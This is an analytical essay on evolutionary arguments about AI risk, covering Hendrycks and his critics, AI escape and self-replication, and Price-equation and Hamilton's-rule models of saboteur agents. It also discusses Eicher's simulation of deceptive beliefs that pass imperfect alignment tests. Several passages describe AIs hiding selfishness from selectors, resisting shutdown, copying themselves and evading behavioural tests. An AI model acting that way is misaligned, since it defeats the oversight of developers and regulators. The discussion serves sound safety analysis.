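The first three differences do little to make AI safer. Boudry and Friederich say that natural selection "loses traction" when developers share improvements across lineages. Bacteria also share genes across lineages, and antibiotic resistance spreads faster as a result. *The evolution of AI*, Open Forum's account of the 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, applies the same point to machines. It suggests that a language model might predict which functions it needs to survive and replicate, and then find code that provides them, rather than wait for a lucky mutation. Such evolution would be less Darwinian by Godfrey-Smith's measures, but could be faster and harder to stop.

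The reply to Hendrycks depends on direction, which Boudry and Friederich call the most important dimension. They divide it into control over variation and control over selection, and give more weight to selection. A breeder who always picks the meekest puppies will end up with meek dogs even if every mutation is random.

### Domestication and the market

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of a "semantic shift". He shows that AI evolves by natural selection in a broad sense that includes breeding, then predicts AI's traits from natural selection in a narrower sense, in which nobody is choosing. In an appendix, he defends ignoring the difference by saying it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that it greatly affects which traits spread.

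This objection is about a definition, and I think it succeeds against the first and third premises taken together. It does not refute the second, because Hendrycks could say that competition prevents people from acting as breeders.

 

They answer that possibility with examples from other dangerous industries. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers want safety and regulators demand it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, although critics once predicted that a race to build cheap reactors would weaken safety standards.

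Boudry and Friederich admit that AI differs from both industries. Engineers can list the ways a reactor fails, but a general-purpose AI system could fail in too many ways to list. Engineers also understand reactors far better than they understand neural networks. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders were similarly ignorant for millennia, knowing nothing of DNA, and that ignorance doesn't make selection favour selfishness. They mention that breeders' potatoes often turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. This example shows that a breeder can get a dangerous trait without choosing it, although the trait here wasn't selfishness.

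Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for a case between deliberate breeding and natural selection, in which people keep the animals they like best without intending to change the breed. Hendrycks's hard-to-remove system fits this description. It counts as domesticated because people make every decision about which systems to keep, yet an unwanted trait still spreads. Calling AI domesticated therefore doesn't settle whether such traits will spread. That is an empirical question about whether buyers, companies and regulators notice the traits and care enough to select against them.

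Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI that works out what people are selecting for and hides its selfishness so that it will be selected. They object that this scenario assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. A Darwinian explanation would need many generations of AIs, each slightly more selfish than the last, with designers failing to respond at any stage. This is a fair objection to Hendrycks's argument, but it does not rule out such an AI if selfish behaviour has another source, such as instrumental convergence.

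Boudry and Friederich's disagreement with him is conditional. They borrow an imaginary example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which millions of robots fight inside a walled jungle for control of a factory, and the winners print their offspring. They agree that such a contest would produce machines that seek dominance and resist being switched off, and they say the same of AIs that copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money. They add that intelligent AIs outside human control might plan their own descendants, so selection still wouldn't be blind. This is little comfort for humans, because the AIs would then set the criterion for selection.

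### Selection for intelligence

In a paper published in PNAS in April 2026, Müller and colleagues accept the distinction between breeding and open selection but doubt that breeding will keep AI under control.

Their main reason is that AI developers select for a different kind of trait. Breeding cows for milk doesn't make them better at escaping, so the farmer still controls which cows reproduce. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, the trait that keeps humans in charge of cows. In a passage that Boudry quotes, the three authors say that this selection is "closing the very gap that enables human control". An AI system also wouldn't need to match human intelligence to be dangerous. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but manipulates the mammals it infects.

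Boudry replies by pointing to chess computers, which programmers have selected for greater ability for decades. They now far outplay any grandmaster but are no harder to control. This is good evidence that ability alone doesn't create a wish to escape, but weaker evidence that more capable systems stay controllable, because a chess program can only choose moves, and no move affects who copies the program. An agent that writes code and operates computers could use those same skills to get around a restriction, whatever its reason.

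Shepherds have bred dogs that are both clever and obedient, so the two traits can go together when the breeder can recognise them and selects for both. Müller and colleagues predict that control will weaken as developers select for ability, and Boudry predicts that it won't. The disagreement is factual, and comparing successive generations of AI systems could in principle help resolve it.

### Many breeders

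The domestication argument seems to assume a single breeder. In another passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues object that AI has many. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and alter the model cheaply. The company may have selected for docility, but a social media platform may then select for engagement, and criminals for skill at attacking computers. Later selectors can bring back traits that the first one removed. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than animal husbandry.

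Boudry answers that domestication usually had many breeders. Countless farmers produced medieval crop varieties, often without a plan. He argues that because people want different things, having many breeders makes it less likely that all AIs will converge on one selfish type. And if a company breeds an addictive chatbot, the harm comes from the company's wish for profit, just as it does when a tobacco company designs a more addictive cigarette.

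Much of this dispute is about words. Boudry traces the harm to human intentions, while Müller and colleagues worry that nobody is in overall control, and both descriptions can fit the same chatbot. Boudry's argument about diversity makes a factual claim, but it has a gap. Dog breeds diverged in the traits their owners wanted to differ. But every AI system, whatever its purpose, spreads only if people keep it or copy it. A trait that makes a system hard to give up could therefore become common among tutors, companions and coding assistants alike.

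The two sides also classify current research differently. Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem, while Boudry sees it as ordinary breeding because people chose the tests that score its coding agents. Boudry is right about this system by the definition of breeding that both sides use.

### Imperfect containment

Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues that imperfect control selects for escape. He even thinks self-replicating AIs are bound to get loose at some point, through accident or malice, but he disagrees with Müller and colleagues about what would happen next.

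Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has run for decades without a catastrophe. He also argues that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts and predators rarely kill off all their prey. KVAB (2026), a press release from the Flemish academy to which Steels belongs, draws the opposite lesson from parasites that exploit their hosts to destruction. Both are right about biology, since a parasite can kill a great many hosts without wiping out the host species. But that can still be a terrible disaster, so Boudry's precedents are mainly evidence against extinction.

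Boudry acknowledges that prehistoric humans, who drove several species of large animals extinct, are an exception to his rule. He argues that those animals were no match for human intelligence, whereas feral AIs would face well-behaved AIs working for people. This argument holds only while the well-behaved AIs stay loyal and roughly as capable as the feral ones.

One of his readers noted, more hopefully, that an escaped dog is feral rather than wild like a wolf, and its descendants keep many of the traits that people bred into dogs. An escaped AI would likewise start out with whatever docility its developers had given it. How long that docility lasted would depend on whether it reduced the number of copies the AI left, as it probably would if people were trying to delete them.

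The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that the remedy is central human control over AI reproduction, and that this control must be "absolute and complete". This follows from the argument about containment, but few safety measures are ever complete. Antibiotics select for resistance and still save lives, so an imperfect control can be worth having even though it becomes less effective with use. *Evolving AI* (2026), the NESS's blog post on the paper, raises a doubt about sealed test environments, because a system prone to deception might convince its users that it was safe and get them to release it.

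### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed his objections into a commentary for PNAS, and Müller and colleagues published a reply on 2 July. Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but Boudry had called Müller and colleagues' view of how near it is "overstated".

Arithmetic supports their first specific point, that behavioural tests can miss rare disasters. If a fault appears once in a million uses, a test of 10,000 uses has about a 1% chance of revealing it. Boudry responds that breeders always chose dogs by their looks and behaviour, without understanding genetics. That is true, but a dog with a hidden fault can bite only the people near it. A company can run the same model on millions of tasks at once, so a one-in-a-million fault would appear quickly.

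This point also weakens some of Boudry's own evidence. He cited the policy analyst Will Rinehart, who argues that competition is producing better-aligned models and points to newer models' higher scores on alignment tests. Those tests also measure behaviour, so higher scores suggest that models have fewer of the faults testers look for, but they provide little evidence about faults that rarely show.

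Müller and colleagues argue that the origin of deception doesn't matter. A system could use the ability to deceive, whether evolved or learned in training, to gain leverage over people and perhaps eventually to replicate. Boudry answers that language models only appear to deceive, because they have no interests of their own to serve. But the two sides define deception differently, and his definition doesn't rule out that outcome. His earlier argument addresses their claim more directly. He said that AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively, so deception reduces a model's chances of having successors, though this applies only to deception that the companies detect.

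Müller and colleagues then cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves, in some cases by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They say that evolution didn't produce this ability, but argue that it makes open selection possible. How reliably systems can copy themselves outside a test is a factual question, and is central to judging how close the danger is. Boudry doesn't address the tests in his rejoinder.

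The exchange about Wuhan is less productive. Müller and colleagues had asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the ancestors of the COVID-19 virus had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have controlled AI throughout its history. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that scientists already knew the routes by which new animal diseases reach humans, and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, and says that a measure such as banning markets in exotic animals would only have lowered the risk. But lowering the risk would still have been valuable, so his answer leaves their case for regulation mostly intact.

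The deepest disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, Müller and colleagues want regulators to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry and Friederich had earlier put the burden on those who warn of selfish AI, concluding that nobody had yet made a compelling case for it arising from market competition.

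Boudry objects that the precautionary principle counts the dangers of a new technology and ignores the harm of going without it. By his account, opposition to Golden Rice, a crop engineered to provide vitamin A, left tens of thousands of children blind or stunted. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine because of blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more of them. He accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks might justify a special rule. But he questions whether experts in machine learning are the right judges, because predicting a system's goals also takes knowledge of psychology and biology. This is a reasonable complaint about some AI researchers, but it fits Müller and Szathmáry poorly because they are evolutionary biologists.

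Who should bear the burden of proof depends on what people would have to give up for a precaution, so evidence about AI can't settle it. The two sides agree on a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the burden of proof hardly matters for that policy. It matters much more for complete central control over copying, which would presumably end the open publication of models.

### What selection acts on

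Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, questions an assumption made throughout the debate, that selection in machine learning acts on whole systems that must survive. In a passage that Boudry quotes, he writes that it acts instead on parameters, architectures and training procedures. An animal's genes spread only if the animal lives long enough to reproduce, whereas a developer keeps a set of weights because it scored well, and can delete the running program without affecting the weights' chances of being copied. Drexler adds that a modern AI "system" may consist of dozens of models that start up for a brief task and then shut down, with no lasting whole that could develop an interest in its own survival.

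This is a strong argument about training, and it explains why years of selection for better models need not have produced a fear of being switched off. It applies less well after release, because Hendrycks's hard-to-remove system persists as a whole, and its persistence affects what the next version looks like. Drexler's description of systems as brief also fits less well when an agent keeps its own memory and tools from one task to the next.

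In contrast, *Darwin's LLMs*, a forum post, holds that natural selection already acts on AI models. It relies on Richard Dawkins's definition of a replicator as anything of which copies exist. Under that definition, every digital file is a replicator, including a spreadsheet. This makes it easy to establish that AI models undergo selection, but selection in this broad sense gives little reason to expect selfishness.

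Contributors to AI safety forums have debated a longer-term argument that does not depend on market competition. It concerns a large network of machines that maintains itself, in which each part has more effects on its surroundings than the network can monitor and correct. Any uncorrected effect that helps a part persist or multiply will tend to accumulate. As the network grows more complex, it can control a smaller fraction of these effects. On this view, even a superintelligent system that set out to protect humans would slowly drift towards whatever conditions suit machines.

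Boudry and Friederich expect the reverse. They predict that natural selection will lose influence as intelligence grows, because an AI far more intelligent than people could design its own successors and would have no reason to submit to a blind process. Critics on the forums add that computers already copy software with almost perfect accuracy and correct the rare errors. The pressure described in the long-term argument is real, but it could be too weak to matter. Human bodies face a similar pressure from their own cells and usually hold off cancer for decades. The argument's defenders have not shown that errors always accumulate faster than they can be corrected, which they would need to show to prove that control must eventually fail.

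The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey asks whether humans and AI might stop being separate competitors. His article *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* is about events in which things that once reproduced separately become parts of a new individual, as when ancient microbes merged to form the complex cell and single cells gave rise to animals. Rainey imagines parents passing the contents of their AI devices on to their children. Person and device would then share a line of descent, and selection could act on the pair.

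If a device and its owner reproduced only together, a device that reduced its owner's chances of reproducing would also leave fewer copies of itself. Selection would favour cooperation within each pair, although pairs might still compete with one another. But a human generation takes decades, while software can change many times in an afternoon. Within one person's lifetime, a variant could spread from device to device at the owners' expense, much as the abnormal mitochondria in *Neurospora* spread within a cell.

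In a passage from *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) that Bownds (2025) reproduces, Rainey and Michael Hochberg describe a single AI that spreads through society's institutions without copying itself. It advises people, learns from them, shapes what they do and modifies its own code. A ban on self-replication would not affect it. Lewontin's conditions would not apply to it in any simple way either, because it is not a population of variants. Any danger it poses is closer to that of Hendrycks's hard-to-remove system, which persists because people have come to depend on it.

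### Measurable thresholds

Rana and Singh, who work at medical research institutions in India, responded to the PNAS paper on 10 July. They find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful, but think that regulators can't enforce it until somebody says how to measure it. They propose checking every agentic system for five properties:

- It can replicate or start new instances on its own.
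- Its prompts, memories, tools, code or other components persist and pass to later versions.
- Something varies those components, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging.
- Rewards, test scores, user engagement, sales or success at evasion favour some variants over others.
- It can act on its surroundings through browsers, cloud services, robots or institutions.

Developers of high-impact systems would also keep a family tree of their components, recording which prompts, memories and merged models came from which. Rana and Singh would allow release only under rules that, for example, bar systems from deploying themselves unsupervised or acquiring cloud computing without human approval, and require them to pass shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions. Every variant would carry a signature that its developer could revoke.

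The proposal turns part of the dispute over definitions into questions an inspector could answer, but it doesn't yet supply thresholds in the usual sense. Nearly every commercial AI product faces selection through sales and test scores, and most pass something on to their successors, so those properties distinguish few systems from the rest. Independent replication distinguishes them much better, but Rana and Singh give no figure for how much replication, or how reliable, should trigger regulation.

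Their strongest example is Continual Harness, a 2026 method in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory while it works. A single agent has heredity and variation but no competitors. If an operator ran a hundred of them and kept copying the most successful agent's memory to the others, that would add selection, and the agents would evolve even if the underlying model's weights never changed.

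## What mathematical models of selection predict

Much of the dispute between Hendrycks and his critics concerns facts that nobody has measured, such as how much buyers and regulators will care about safety. But given a rule for scoring agents and a rule for copying them, we can calculate exactly whether a selfish trait spreads. A trait that doesn't spread under one scoring rule can spread under another, even if the agents stay the same.

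### The Price equation

In the early 1970s, the American scientist George Price published an equation that splits any evolutionary change into two parts. A common form is:

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

Here *z* is any measurable trait, such as the typical length of a chatbot's answers, and Δ*z̄* is the change in its average from one generation to the next. Fitness, *w*, is measured as the number of copies made. Average fitness, *w̄*, is 1 whenever the population stays the same size.

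The first term on the right is the covariance of fitness and the trait, and it represents selection. It is positive if variants with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. The second term is the average difference between parents and their copies, weighted by the number of copies each parent leaves. It covers every cause of change except selection. Even a lightning strike would belong there, according to Frank (2012) in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*. Biologists often call this term "change in transmission" because mutation is a typical cause.

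Suppose a company has four chatbots, whose answers average 100, 200, 300 and 400 words (*z*). Users like long answers, so the company deletes the first chatbot and makes a second copy of the last. The fitnesses (*w*) are 0, 1, 1 and 2. The average of *w* times *z* is 325, and subtracting the product of the averages of *w* and *z*, 1 × 250, gives a covariance of 75 words. If the company then fine-tunes every chatbot to shorten its answers by 20 words, the second term is −20. The average length rises by 55 words, from 250 to 305. To keep the average at 250, the company would have had to shorten each chatbot's answers by 75 words.

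To prove this, let *qᵢ* be the fraction of the population that belongs to variant *i*, and let *qᵢ′* be the fraction of the next generation that descends from it. Let *zᵢ* be the variant's trait and *zᵢ′* the average trait of its descendants. The change in the population's average trait is Σ*qᵢ′zᵢ′* − Σ*qᵢzᵢ*. Adding and subtracting Σ*qᵢ′zᵢ* turns this into Σ(*qᵢ′* − *qᵢ*)*zᵢ* + Σ*qᵢ′*(*zᵢ′* − *zᵢ*). The first sum is the effect of changing the variants' frequencies while holding their traits fixed, and the second is the effect of then changing the traits at the new frequencies.

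Separating the two terms clarifies Boudry's argument, from the dispute about breeding, that AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively. Retraining a model before copying it affects the second term, while refusing to copy it affects the first. A company could retrain its models extensively while its customers' choices pushed the first term the other way, and the outcome would depend on which effect was larger.

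Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, builds his theory on comparing how fast selection changes a trait with how fast transmission changes it. He starts from the biologist George Williams's definition of a gene as hereditary information that selection changes several times faster than it changes on its own. If transmission changes a trait faster than selection can, the population doesn't accumulate adaptations in that trait. This makes Boudry and Friederich's claim that natural selection weakens when developers redesign their systems heavily more precise. The claim holds for traits that the redesign scrambles, but selection can still act on a trait that survives every redesign, perhaps because it comes from training data that everyone reuses.

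Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield, in a book that Frank quotes, call the Price equation the equivalent of a tautology and complain that it can mislead people into thinking they have built a model. Matthijs van Veelen and his colleagues compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you should score one more goal than your opponent. Frank, who had also called the equation a mathematical tautology, replies that much of mathematics consists of writing the same thing in a more useful form. Both sides have a point. The equation can't predict anything until somebody specifies what determines *w*. It also covers only one step at a time, so following a population for several generations requires a rule for updating the fitnesses each generation.

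Like Lewontin's conditions, the equation is neutral between breeding and open selection.

### Learning algorithms in the same form

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives from Price's equation a formula that also covers gradient descent:

Δ*θ̄* = **Mf** + **b** + **ξ**

The symbol *θ̄* stands for a list of average trait values or the connection strengths of a single neural network. The "force" **f** is how steeply performance improves as each value changes. The "metric" **M** determines how far the system moves in response to that force. The "bias" **b** covers changes with other causes, such as momentum from earlier steps, and **ξ** is random noise.

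In natural selection, **M** describes how much the members of the population vary. If every animal in a herd has legs of the same length, selection can't make the herd's legs longer, even if longer legs would be an advantage. In basic gradient descent, **M** is a fixed step size, the same in every direction. Adam, a popular method for training neural networks, rescales its steps using the history of earlier ones and adds momentum. CMA-ES, an advanced evolution strategy, tests random candidates around a central one and moves the centre towards the best of them. It is also designed to maintain variation, which strong natural selection tends to use up.

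Frank says his law is not an empirical hypothesis, so this common form can't show that gradient descent inherits evolution's dangers, or that evolution is as safe as gradient descent. The formula doesn't specify what performance depends on. If a candidate's performance depends only on its own parameters, **f** points towards doing the task better, but it can also point towards making rivals do worse if candidates can affect one another.

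### Small mutations and gradient descent

For one simple kind of neuroevolution, the match with gradient descent goes well beyond a common notation. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed this procedure:

1. Calculate the network's loss *U*, the error that training should reduce.
2. Add a small random number to every connection strength. The numbers come from a bell curve with mean zero and variance *σ*².
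3. If the loss has not increased, keep the mutant. If it has increased by Δ*U*, keep the mutant with probability *e*^(−*β*Δ*U*), and otherwise go back to the old network. A larger *β* means a stricter test.
4. Repeat.

Nobody calculates a slope at any point. But a mutation is as likely to go uphill as downhill, and the test rejects some of the uphill ones, so the average step goes downhill. Whitelam and colleagues prove that as the mutations become very small, each connection strength *xᵢ* changes as follows:

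d*xᵢ*/d*t* = −(*βσ*²/2) ∂*U*/∂*xᵢ* + noise

Averaged over many independent runs, this process is gradient descent with a learning rate of *βσ*²/2. If *β* is infinite, so that no harmful mutation survives, the average step still points straight down the slope, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is. Engineers sometimes limit the step length in gradient descent in a similar way.

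The researchers checked the result on networks that learned to reproduce a sine wave. The largest had eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters. Individual evolutionary runs scattered around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 100 runs produced essentially the same network as gradient descent. In a smaller network with a less strict test, single runs looked nothing like gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs came close to it.

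The proof requires small mutations and a loss that is a fixed function of the network's own parameters. It doesn't require a population, because each mutant competes only with its parent. Running many copies side by side doesn't change the result as long as they don't interact.

Under those conditions, switching from gradient descent to evolution adds no pressure towards competitive behaviour. Whether a mutation survives depends on how it changes its own network's loss, so harming another network can't help it survive. The proof doesn't cover large mutations, but this reasoning does, as it did for the maze controllers that ran alone.

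The match also means that this kind of evolution shares gradient descent's faults. Whitelam and colleagues point out that if two methods produce the same network, it will also behave the same way in new situations. If gradient descent would teach an agent to go to red things instead of doors, this kind of evolution usually would too. Switching methods also wouldn't fix a flaw in the score.

The correspondence fails when mutations are large. Moderately large mutations still allow learning, but along a different path, and very large ones prevent learning in any reasonable time. Whitelam and colleagues also exclude methods that change a network's wiring and methods in which members of the population communicate. Coevolution violates the requirement of a fixed loss, because the opponents change too. The proof covers networks of any design, but experimenters have to find by trial and error how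 small the mutations must be. Experiments with a sine wave and a few thousand parameters provide little guidance for a large language model.

### Four agents and a saboteur

The effect of selection can depend heavily on whether agents can interact, as a small example shows. Four agents each score 10 on a task. After every round, a copy of the highest scorer replaces the lowest scorer, with ties broken at random. Population-based training uses similar replacement rules. A mutation then turns one of the four agents into a saboteur, which puts 1 point's worth of effort into trying to spoil the others' work.

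If each agent works alone, the saboteur's effort is wasted. It scores 9, the others score 10, and a copy of an honest agent replaces it. Let *z* be 1 for a saboteur and 0 for an honest agent. The saboteur leaves no copies, so the average of *w* times *z* is 0. Subtracting the product of the averages of *w* and *z*, 1 × 0.25, gives a covariance of −0.25, and the share of saboteurs falls from 25% to zero.

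Now suppose the four agents share a task in which each saboteur takes 3 points from every other agent. The first saboteur still scores 9, but the honest agents drop to 7, so a copy of the saboteur replaces one honest agent. The average of *w* times *z* is now 2/4, the covariance is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and the share of saboteurs rises from 25% to 50%. Each copy is exact, so the second term of the Price equation is zero in both cases.

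| Saboteurs | Score of each saboteur | Score of each honest agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | 40 |
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 30 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | – | 0 |

After three rounds, every agent is a saboteur and scores zero, which is less than the honest agents scored at the start. At each stage the rule copied the best performer, as the designer intended. Selection depends only on how an agent scores relative to its current rivals, and a saboteur always scores 2 points more than an honest agent, because it loses 1 point by sabotaging and avoids the 3 points of damage it does to every other agent. If a saboteur lost 4 points instead of 1, the first one would score 6 against the honest agents' 7 and would disappear.

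Retraining could keep the share of saboteurs from growing. After the first round there are two saboteurs, and retraining one of them to be honest would bring the share back to 25%. In the Price equation, the second term would be −0.25 and would cancel the first. The developer would have to retrain after every round, because the scoring would keep rewarding sabotage.

Scoring agents alone is more effective, but it may not eliminate saboteurs, because copying errors can keep producing them while selection removes them. In his 2011 article, Frank derives the classic result that a harmful mutation settles at a frequency of about *μ*/*s*, where *μ* is the rate at which copying creates it and *s* is the fraction by which it reduces fitness. If agents left copies in proportion to their scores, a saboteur with 9 points instead of 10 would have an *s* of 0.1. With one new saboteur in every thousand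 copies, about 1% of a large population would be saboteurs at any time.

Scoring agents in isolation has a more serious weakness, because some agents may sabotage only when they have rivals. Working alone, such an agent would put no effort into sabotage and score the full 10, so isolated scoring would neither favour the trait nor remove it. The trait could still become common by chance or for some other reason, and nobody would notice until the agents worked together.

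### Hamilton's rule

The British biologist W. D. Hamilton is best known for explaining why animals help their relatives. His rule says that selection favours a trait when

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the individual with the trait, *b* is the total benefit to those it affects, and *r* is their relatedness to it. Relatedness is how much more likely they are to share the trait than individuals drawn at random from the population. As *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) recounts, Hamilton later used Price's mathematics to bring kin selection and group selection into one theory.

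The rule follows from the covariance term. If an individual's fitness is *w* = *w*₀ − *cz* + *by*, where *y* is the share of its partners that have the trait, then Cov(*w*, *z*) = −*c* Var(*z*) + *b* Cov(*y*, *z*), where Var is the variance. This is positive when *rb* > *c*, where *r* = Cov(*y*, *z*)/Var(*z*). The derivation doesn't involve genes or family trees, so experimenters have been able to test the rule with evolving robots.

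For sabotage, *c* is 1 and *b* is −9, because the saboteur takes 3 points from each of three partners. A negative *b* can still satisfy the rule if *r* is also negative, as it is among the four agents. The only saboteur in the group has three honest partners, while the whole group is 25% saboteurs, so its partners resemble it less than a random draw from the group would. In a group of *n* whose members compete only with each other, relatedness is −1/(*n* − 1), or −1/3 here. The product *rb* is therefore 3, which exceeds the cost of 1 by 2 points, the saboteur's constant lead. Biologists use the term "spite" for behaviour that harms both the actor and others.

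The same sabotage can fail in a shared task if the developer changes which agents compete with each other. Suppose a large population works in random teams of four, but each agent competes with the whole population, leaving copies in proportion to its score. If a fraction *p* of the population are saboteurs, a saboteur scores 9 − 9*p* on average and an honest agent scores 10 − 9*p*. The saboteur still harms its teammates, but they are now a tiny fraction of its competitors, and it scores 1 point less than the average honest agent.

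| Arrangement | Relatedness of partners | *rb* | Saboteur's average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent works alone | No partners | 0 | −1 |
| One team of four, with copying inside it | −1/3 | 3 | +2 |
| Random teams from a large population | About 0 | About 0 | About −1 |
| Teams of identical copies in a large population | 1 | −9 | −10 |

Protection against sabotage is strongest in the case shown in the last row of the table, because a saboteur's victims are copies of itself. But Hendrycks worries that AIs that resemble one another could favour their own kind over people. Hamilton's rule doesn't rule this out, because people are not part of the population being copied. Harming them lowers an agent's fitness only if it affects the agent's score or somebody's decision to copy it.

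### Scoring whole groups

Another remedy is to change the level of selection from individual agents to teams. If a team of four honest agents scores 40 in total and a team of four saboteurs scores 0, the developer can copy the first team as a unit and delete the second. The share of saboteurs then falls from 50% to zero in one step. With each team treated as a single individual, the fitnesses are 2 and 0, and the covariance between fitness and the share of saboteurs is −0.5.

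The Price equation can account for selection among teams and selection among their members at once. When it is applied first to teams, its second term contains the changes inside each team between rounds of team selection, which can themselves result from selection among the members. Frank describes selection within groups as a transmission bias in the analysis of selection between groups. In the example, team selection removes saboteurs while selection inside the teams adds them.

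The balance depends partly on how often teams are compared. Suppose every team starts with one saboteur, and members replace one another for three rounds before the developer compares the teams. By then every team consists entirely of saboteurs and scores zero, so the developer has no basis for choosing between them. If some teams had started without a saboteur, they would have won the first comparison. Frank makes the general point that selection within groups increasingly dominates as more rounds of it occur for each round of selection between groups. A developer who wanted cooperative teams would therefore want to compare teams often or stop members from replacing one another.

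Team selection also shifts the incentive to harm competitors from individuals to teams. Teams whose members never harm each other could still gain by sabotaging other teams, if they could affect those teams' scores.

### Breeding through an imperfect test

All these examples assume that the score measures what the designer cares about. In practice, breeders of AI have to rely on tests. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulates what happens over many generations when the tests are imperfect.

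Each simulated model holds a fixed number of "beliefs", and each belief has an alignment signal and a true value. The alignment signal is how much the belief helps the model on an alignment test, and the true value is how much good or harm it does in the world. The correlation between the two, *ρ*, is 1 if the test tracks true value perfectly and 0 if the test gives no information about it. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value is negative. This doesn't imply intent, since the simulated models can't plan.

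In each generation the models take a test whose questions activate some of their beliefs. A model's fitness is the average signal of the activated beliefs, and models with higher fitness are more likely to become parents. True value has no direct effect on which models leave copies.

In the simplest version, the two numbers come from a pair of bell curves centred on zero. The expected share of deceptive beliefs before any selection is then

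1/4 − arcsin(*ρ*)/(2*π*)

This gives a share of deceptive beliefs of 25% for a useless test, about 17% when *ρ* is 0.5, about 10% when it is 0.8, and zero for a perfect test. With a useless test, selection raised the share from 25% to about 35%. The test removed beliefs with negative signals, whether or not they were harmful, so beliefs with positive signals, including the deceptive ones, made up a larger share of those left. If it had removed every belief with a negative signal, half of the remaining beliefs would have been deceptive.

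The average true value at the end rose from −0.03 with a useless test to 0.40 with a perfect one, while test scores were about 0.4 whichever test was used. The scores therefore couldn't be used to predict how much good or harm the models would do. The Price equation explains why true value varied with the quality of the test. True value affects fitness only through its association with the signal, so selection improves it only as far as the two are correlated.

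Eicher then tried a less even mixture of beliefs, with three clusters. Benign beliefs had an average value and signal of 0.7, neutral beliefs had low averages for both, and deceptive beliefs had an average value of −0.7 but the same average signal as benign ones. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the initial beliefs, about 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. When it supplied 50%, about 55% were.

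Eicher calls the first result troubling, but the rise from 10% to 32% partly reflects a change in definition. The 10% counts only beliefs from the deceptive cluster, whereas the 32% counts beliefs from any cluster that have a positive signal and a negative value. Neutral beliefs had an average value of just 0.1, so some of them would have counted as deceptive under the second definition from the start. The design also prevented the test from separating the average benign belief from the average deceptive one. When the three clusters were about equal in size, the final true value was close to zero, as expected if the test removed neutral beliefs and kept benign and deceptive ones equally.

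The strength of selection, meaning how heavily test scores influenced which models became parents, had surprisingly little effect on the final share of deceptive beliefs. In the simplest version, that share stayed between 19% and 21% across the whole range Eicher tried. Stronger selection mostly made the population settle faster, because without mutation, models could only inherit sets of beliefs that already existed.

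Mutation gave selection more variants to act on, and under the strongest selection it raised the final test score from 0.70 to 0.96. But in the runs with mutation, average true value fell from −0.058 under the weakest selection to −0.083 under the strongest. That drop is too small to conclude that stricter selection made the models more harmful. It is clearer that large gains on the test brought no gain in true value.

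In the last set of simulations, the breeder could respond. An adaptive test replaced weak or redundant questions with new ones, such as questions aimed at deceptive beliefs that had become common. Used alone, it lowered average true value by 0.06 compared with the baseline. Eicher suggests that targeting common deceptive beliefs may temporarily disrupt the population before it adapts. In another scenario, the correlation between signal and value gradually improved, as if evaluators were getting better at evaluating. This cut the share of deceptive beliefs by about 4 percentage points, but test scores fell by 0.10. Eicher calls that drop economically destructive, although any part of the scores that came from deceptive beliefs had little value.

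Only the combination of adaptive tests, improving evaluators and mutation clearly helped. It reduced the deceptive share by about 9 points and raised true value by 0.12, with no significant change in test scores. Eicher's conclusion lists test scores as a third significant improvement, but the results do not support this. Eicher didn't try the measures in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three were necessary. The simulation also assumes that evaluators improve, without providing a method that a company could use to improve them. In practice, the hard part is finding a test that tracks true value better.

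Several other assumptions limit how far the simulation's results apply to real models. Its beliefs are separate items whose effects add up, whereas behaviours in a neural network interact. All its evaluators want the same thing. Harm never reduces a model's chances of being a parent, although a real company might withdraw a model after a public disaster. Eicher proposes adding such penalties in future work. The models also can't affect one another's scores. Deceptive beliefs spread without the competition that drove the sabotage example, so isolating candidates from one another would not have stopped them.

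## Experiments with self-copying programs and evolved robots

The saboteurs and Eicher's simulated models were scored by a rule that somebody had written. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a world with no such rule. Ray, a biologist, argues that in any computer model of evolution, whatever does the copying also determines what counts as fitness. An outside procedure does the copying in an evolutionary algorithm, but Tierra's programs copy themselves, so any trait that leads to more copies can spread.

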